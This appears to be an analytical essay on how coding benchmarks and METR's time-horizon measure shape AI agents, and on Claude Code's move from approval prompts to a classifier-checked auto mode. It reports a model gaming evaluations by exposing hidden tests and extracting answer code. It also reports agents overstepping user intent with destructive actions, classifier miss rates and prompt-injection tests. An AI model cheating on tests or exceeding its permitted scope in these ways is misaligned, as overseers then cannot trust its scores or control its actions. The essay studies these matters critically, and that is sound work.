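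OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests decide whether an edit counts. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch edits that break something else. The model can't see any of the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

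Under this rule, a model gets no credit for asking a question, and nobody is there to answer one. A wrong answer carries no penalty either, so the model does best by submitting something every time, however low its confidence, as Cursor's Tab would with no penalty for rejected suggestions.

One issue in the benchmark is a request to fix a tool that draws diagrams of code but ignores Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. A contributor to the real project could have asked the maintainers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that people originally wrote such issues and fixes for each other, often over long exchanges. The benchmark includes the first message and the final code but not the conversation between them.

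Autonomy was an explicit aim of SWE-bench from the start. The 2023 paper describes progress on the benchmark as a step toward models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous."

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI noticed early on that some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Developers were soon routinely reporting scores on this subset when they released models.

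Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score roughly 84 percent, close to the existing record.

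Some models also passed flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from a later version's release notes. This is contamination, meaning that the answers had been in the training data. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

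The replacement did not stay useful for long either. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and stopped recommending it.

If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 70 percent. The best model scored high enough that it must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. On others, the model probably guessed or remembered a requirement it hadn't been given. A lab that used this score to choose between checkpoints would have rewarded confident guesses where a careful programmer would have asked for clarification.

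### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage on SWE-bench means little once the set of problems changes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a unit that could outlast any one set: the time a skilled person needs for a task that the AI model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. The suite it used in early 2026 had 228.
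2. Skilled people do the tasks while METR times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. For 29 percent of tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure.
3. An AI agent, which is the model plus software that lets it use tools, makes about six attempts at each task on its own.
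4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the equation for the curve as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*.

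Suppose an invented agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94 | 16 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 20 | 1 to 4 |
| 1,024 minutes | 6 | 1 to 16 |

Each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success, which makes *β* about 0.69. With *α* at 4.16, *α*/*β* is 6, and 2⁶ is 64, so the agent's 50 percent horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is 16 minutes, so someone who needs it to succeed four times in five can trust it only with tasks a quarter as long.

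Suppose that seven months later the developer releases a successor with twice the odds of success on every task. Its 50 percent horizon is 128 minutes, and the doubling time is seven months. At that pace, horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold if they double every four months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. People often misread it as the time an agent can run alone. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the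 rest.

### From 50 minutes to the limits of the test

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. A later version of the paper gives about 110 minutes for o3. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

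METR then began to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next month, METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures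 a robust measurement.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, and describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the summary gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

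### How far to trust the horizon

METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work. They have complete instructions and are scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The times it reports for humans are also for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an experienced employee would be faster.

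*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that tasks a program can score are also the ones where reinforcement learning works best. The time horizon may therefore be longest on the tasks that labs can most easily train models to do.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

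The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

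### How the scores became targets

METR's chart reached people who would never read its methods. Nguyen and Fithian report that The New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and they presume that it also persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns. Campaigners for slowing AI down used the same chart. Labs have an obvious reason to want their next model to score near the top of an outside measure that both investors and critics watch, though wanting a high score does not by itself change how a model behaves.

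A SWE-bench problem is nearly a training problem already. Reinforcement learning needs a task, a place to attempt it and a reward, and SWE-bench supplies an issue, a copy of the project and a set of tests. A lab can build thousands of similar problems from other projects without copying any from the benchmark, or it can buy them from suppliers. Developers call these packages RL environments. The buyer needs a reward that is inexpensive to compute, and will probably judge a purchase partly by whether familiar benchmark scores rise afterwards. A supplier therefore has little reason to include a simulated user the model could ask questions, since simulating one costs money and doesn't raise the score.

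Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works there because a program can check the answers. Cursor's work on Composer 2 is a documented example of this process, from training in simulated coding sessions to scores on CursorBench.

There is some direct evidence that benchmark scores influence decisions inside labs. OpenAI writes that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, and that evaluation results inform its decisions about safety and deployment. SWE-bench Verified measured a kind of progress that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model has become dangerous. But these statements are general, and no public account describes a lab choosing a checkpoint for its SWE-bench score in as much detail as employees described GPT-4o's flattering update.

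A high score can also be unwelcome, because some safety commitments take effect at a given level of capability. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. METR had estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Investors may see faster progress as a reason to buy, even though it would be a reason for more caution under the safety policy.

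### OpenAI's measure of its own research

OpenAI has gone further and is deliberately designing systems to meet a target it set in the same units. In the fall of 2025 it announced it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the intern goal, based on its own measurements.

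To track progress, OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers actually hand to agents. In the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. A November report gave the share that agents completed with nobody stepping in, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarizes:

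| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months.

METR's equation can convert these numbers into rough time horizons. If we use the geometric midpoint of each range, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. That is close to METR's pace but starts from a much lower level. The same curve puts the 80 percent horizon at only about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though it extrapolates far from two data points to get these estimates.

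Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds a wide gap between time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and those inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Real research depends on knowledge missing from the instructions, which probably explains much of the difference and gives agents a reason to ask questions.

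OpenAI's measure may discourage agents from asking questions. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only work that agents completed unaided. If answering an agent's question counts as intervening, an agent that asks one good question and then does excellent work adds no more to the figure than one that fails. Anyone relying on the published percentage would miss this difference, though OpenAI's researchers would surely see it.

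### Whether autonomy would have risen anyway

METR's trend starts in 2019, four years before SWE-bench came out and six years before METR published its time-horizon measure. METR calculated the early figures afterwards, so no developer could have been aiming for them.

The later speed-up isn't evidence that METR's chart drove progress either. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one general index, and found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's trend sped up by 40 percent that October, five months before anyone outside METR had seen the chart. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. SWE-bench existed by then and may have helped, but an effect specific to one coding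 benchmark would be unlikely to show up so strongly in a general index.

Demand inside the labs was strong too. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August 2026, and $2,400 by October. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These people complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop," so they were not relying on a chart to judge what agents were worth.

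METR's part in the process is only to measure what models can do. It tests models that others have built, and a company is free to let a model with a ten-hour horizon do nothing except make suggestions. But when a developer trains on similar tasks or keeps whichever checkpoint scores best, the benchmark also affects how models behave, because the developer is then selecting for the habits that score well.

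Agents would very probably have become more capable and more independent without SWE-bench or the time horizon, given how early OpenAI set out to build them and how much its own staff use them. The benchmarks more plausibly influenced what sort of agent arrived first, one with much more practice at self-contained jobs that a program can check than at working out with another person what the job is. METR's November results fit this account, but they would also fit if labs had trained on any checkable task without being influenced by SWE-bench.

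### Benchmarks that reward restraint

METR's scoring already requires restraint, because an agent that gets the right answer by forbidden means scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much such a rule matters. A lab that trained on similar tasks would reward cheating if it failed to catch it.

Headline scores have put less emphasis on whether an agent stops to ask, though smaller tests cover this, such as the *CONTRA* study and Cursor's internal checks on Composer. A general benchmark could cover it too by changing how it awards points. Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one loses *b*, and stopping to ask earns *s*. To get the best expected score, an agent whose chance of success is *p* should go ahead only when *p* is greater than (*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*). With *b* and *s* at zero, as on SWE-bench, it should always go ahead. With *b* at 1 and *s* at 0.2, it should ask whenever its chance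 of success is below 60 percent.

If every question earns 0.2, a weak model can collect points by asking questions without doing any work, a problem Cursor ran into with Composer. The scorer has to reward only questions whose answers would change the result, which requires knowing what information is missing from each task.

OpenAI's auditors have already compiled much of that information by flagging tasks whose descriptions omit something the tests require, because such tasks are useless for measuring coding skill. If a simulated maintainer supplied the function's name when asked, the diagram-tool problem would fairly test whether a model checks before it guesses.

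## Claude Code: from approving every action to automatic approval

Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for stopping to ask, but at launch Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needed the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. It could read files on the programmer's computer without asking. By November 2026, most new sessions started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. In this mode the agent rarely asks the user for approval and instead reports what it has done.

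### How the prompts disappeared

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users tired of the approval prompts within weeks. The more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Users could also avoid the prompts. An allow-rule approves every command of a certain kind in advance, and bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts. Users who start bypass mode with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option see a warning in the option's name.

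In the fall of 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, which uses the computer's operating system to limit what the agent's commands can reach. Commands can change files only in the project's folder and have no network access by default, so the agent can run them without asking. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presented it as a way to make Claude Code more secure and more autonomous, and InfoQ (2025) reported that the company also wanted to end the constant interruptions. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine don't work inside it.

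Auto mode takes much less setup. Anthropic introduced it on March 24, 2026, as a preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and all users could choose it by July 10. On August 14 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began extending that default to most Claude apps. By late November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

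| Arrangement | What runs without a person's approval | What still checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Reading files | The user approves the rest |
| Manual mode with allow-rules | Also any command that matches a rule | Nothing, for matching commands |
| Sandbox | Commands inside the boundary | Limits set by the operating system |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |
| Auto mode | Whatever the second model allows | The second model, for riskier actions |

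Anthropic took each of these steps deliberately and explained it publicly. Users' habits were much of the reason, and at least one customer had independently developed the same design. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes a prototype that sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90 percent and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

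### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them later. Everything else, including most commands and anything that uses the network, goes to the second model, a classifier that decides whether to block it.

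The classifier looks at what the user has written and what the agent is about to do, but not at the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the command, because the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

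Each check has two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and the classifier reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. With the second stage, the system blocked only 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in return for fewer false alarms. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

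In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that an early version of the classifier missed 81 percent of dangerous actions on tasks whose permitted scope they had deliberately left unclear. They consider this a different workload from Anthropic's, so they don't see their result as contradicting its figures.

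According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. A user who accepts the default therefore gets an agent that asks fewer questions about the task and requests permission less often.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figures behind the August decision. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of these rules allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gave them, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter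 of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if 99 percent were safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas they have little reason to refuse a harmless command. The allow-rules and the bypass sessions are better evidence of what users wanted, because people had to set them up deliberately.

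Auto mode removed a check for some users, but it added one for those who had relied on the broadest allow-rules or on bypass mode. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets those rules aside because they would let commands skip the classifier. A programmer who had allowed every Python command would therefore have those commands checked in auto mode.

Productivity gave companies another reason to switch. Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because keen and productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it. The figure also includes every proposed change, whether or not it was useful. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Zhou describes starting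 an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence that auto mode is safer comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

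The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

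The gap is too large to dismiss, though its size probably depends on the setting. The testers were not protecting their own work, and a programmer with a company's customer database at stake would presumably read more carefully. But real users may also have been clicking "approve" for months, which could make them less careful. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. The classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, where the agent was trying to help but went too far.

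### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that allow their data to be used for training and analysis. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

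But these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 per 10,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If it flagged sessions equally often in both modes, auto mode would be much safer.

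Users also choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for risky work. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would carry more risk of serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The experiment with testers avoided this problem because every command went to both a person and the classifier.

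Outside firms tested how auto mode handles attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 percent to 7. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of its 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time, on average, against Claude models in bypass mode with no additional safeguards, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The programmer Willison (2026), who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

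### Habituated users as the baseline

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic had called a 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. It intended auto mode for people in bypass mode and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. At the March launch, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

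Five months later, auto mode became the default for people who had never chosen a mode. The change had much less effect on the people auto mode was originally meant for, because anyone who had set a different default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. It therefore mainly affected people who had been getting prompts. Those who had approved everything without looking are probably safer now, but careful reviewers now have a classifier deciding for them unless they switch back.

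The experiment shows that the classifier does better than tired users, who are tired partly because they were asked about every action. That comparison is reasonable because Anthropic's actual users are tired, but it doesn't show that the classifier beats the best use of a person's attention. A system that asked five important questions a day might get much better answers than one that asked 200 trivial ones. Some customers are already building something like this. For example, Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

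*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent guide, judges that Claude Code can now do more than one person can supervise just by watching. Soldani trusts limits that software enforces, such as sandboxes and an organization's rules, more than instructions to the agent. Anthropic largely agrees that containment has to back up any classifier, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

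Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It announced that auto mode makes models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours, and longer runs use more of what Anthropic sells. A public disaster would also hurt the company badly, so it has reason to want auto mode to be safe. Neither interest makes the numbers wrong, but Anthropic designed or commissioned the main studies and decided what to publish, and outside researchers can't check the session data.

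When Anthropic announced in October that it was extending the default to most Claude apps, it noted that the published data were specific to Claude Code. It had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. But someone who uses Claude to handle email may have no equivalent of version control, which often lets programmers undo an agent's edits.

Anthropic's standard for acceptable risk has also changed. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That level of access is now routine. Anthropic explains the change by saying that failures have become less likely, even as the damage one could do keeps growing, and that it would now lose more by not using such agents. Each of these judgments may be right, but together they mean that the company's baseline for acceptable risk keeps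 moving, as the baseline did in YouTube's tests.

### How small increases in risk add up

Two simple calculations illustrate how a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable total. They are not estimates of the risk from Claude Code.

Suppose a company approves any release that is at most 10 percent riskier than the last one. After 12 releases that each add the full 10 percent, risk is 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times its starting level, even though every approval followed the rule. If the company had instead required every release to stay within 20 percent of the original's risk, it would have stopped at the second release, which is 21 percent riskier than the original.

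Small steps are also much harder to measure than large ones. If the starting rate is 2.4 percent, the share of flagged auto mode sessions with serious unrequested harm, a 10 percent increase would raise it to 2.64 percent. A team would need about 67,000 flagged sessions from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. After 12 releases with such increases, the rate would be about 7.5 percent, and detecting the difference from the original release would take fewer than 300 flagged sessions from each. A team that compares each release only with the one before it could easily miss this larger change.

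A new release is not necessarily riskier than the last, and Anthropic's account suggests that the chance of a failure has been falling. Random changes in risk between releases would mostly cancel out, but they add up if something favors the riskier version each time, for example when an agent that asks fewer questions also finishes more work.

Total harm equals the rate of harm multiplied by the amount of work, so it can rise even while the rate falls. Suppose an agent causes 26 harmful incidents in 10,000 hours of unattended work. An improved version causes 10 in the same time, a 2.6-fold drop that matches the ratio between 6.3 and 2.4 percent. If people trust the improved version enough to run it for 40,000 hours, it will cause 40 incidents instead of 26.

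Whether this has happened with Claude Code depends on how much unattended work has grown, which Anthropic has not reported. If it grew by only 25 percent, like the pull requests, total harm would fall by about half. If it grew ninefold, like the time between interruptions, total harm would be nearly three and a half times as high. But the ninefold figure measures how long Claude goes without stopping, and a person might have spent many of those hours clicking "approve". More total harm could also be worth accepting if useful work grew faster than the harm, as when people drive further in safer cars.

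The damage from each incident can also change, since a mistake in a live system usually does more damage than one in a draft. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) follows a February study of how long Claude Code runs and how often people approve its actions automatically. It examined about 400,000 sessions and found that the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026.

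### The hip implant with 95 ancestors

Medical device regulation in the United States is a well-documented case of judging each version against its predecessors. The maker of a new device can often avoid clinical trials through the 510(k) process by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already cleared, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the rules took effect in 1976. Equivalence means only that the new device is no less safe and effective than its predicate, which may never have been tested.

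In July 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this process to clear DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. There was no clinical study. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

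The researchers Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. A surgeon's blog post, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), quotes their findings at length. Some of those devices had gone out of use because they performed poorly. The University of California, San Francisco, explains in *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

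*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how, over several cycles of small changes, regulators can clear a device that hardly resembles the last one anyone tested. DePuy also compared separate features of the ASR XL with separate earlier devices, and nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination. Long ancestries are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors.

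AI agents could go wrong in much the same way. A company might separately approve a more capable model, longer tasks, access to email and automatic approval, each because it was about as safe as what came before. A customer would then get all four together. Although it would cost more, the company could test the combination against a fixed standard, which DePuy was able to avoid doing.

The comparison has limits. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment before changing its default, which DePuy didn't have to do. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, whereas replacing a hip takes surgery, although it can't recall a password that an agent has already leaked. Most 510(k) clearances don't end in disaster, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg write that laboratory tests usually keep the risk from small changes under control.

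Since May 2016, the FDA has required makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to submit each device for full approval, according to its *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. None has been on the American market with that approval since, the FDA reports in its general information on hip implants.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to civilization as a whole. She contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, which she compares to a frog in slowly heating water, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible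 collapse.

In her account, the harms have to interact, not just add up, so that each makes the next one worse. Suppose AI-generated falsehoods reduce trust in the news while automated cyberattacks disrupt banks. A bank failure then does more damage because fewer people believe the government's reassurances.

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who disagrees with her and holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive event. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since her final shock could count as Ord's decisive moment, with the slow weakening as its cause. But someone looking only for the decisive moment might ignore the years of weakening that made it possible.

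A more practical objection is that societies also repair damage and learn from it. Hip registries revealed problems with the ASR XL implant within about two years of its American clearance, and regulators later closed the route through which it had been cleared. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis holds only if harm builds up faster than people can repair it. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell how close any society is to one.

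The same condition determines whether incidents with coding agents could contribute to such a process. Little damage accumulates if an agent deletes a database and the team restores it from a backup an hour later. But if the team has let agents run its systems for so long that nobody remembers how to restore the backup, the next failure will be harder to recover from.

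## Simulated markets: experiments on what competition selects

In simulated markets, researchers can rerun competition with a different metric to see which versions survive, which nobody can do with the real history of ChatGPT or Claude Code. The researchers choose the payments and start every run from the same point.

### Twenty agents in two markets

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They had to solve it without a calculator, and a typical problem was (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote, with no fine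 for errors.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, without knowing what had made the original successful. This setup meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection.

At first, most agents couldn't survive for long. The average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines and 209 in the market that charged for tokens. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

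| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
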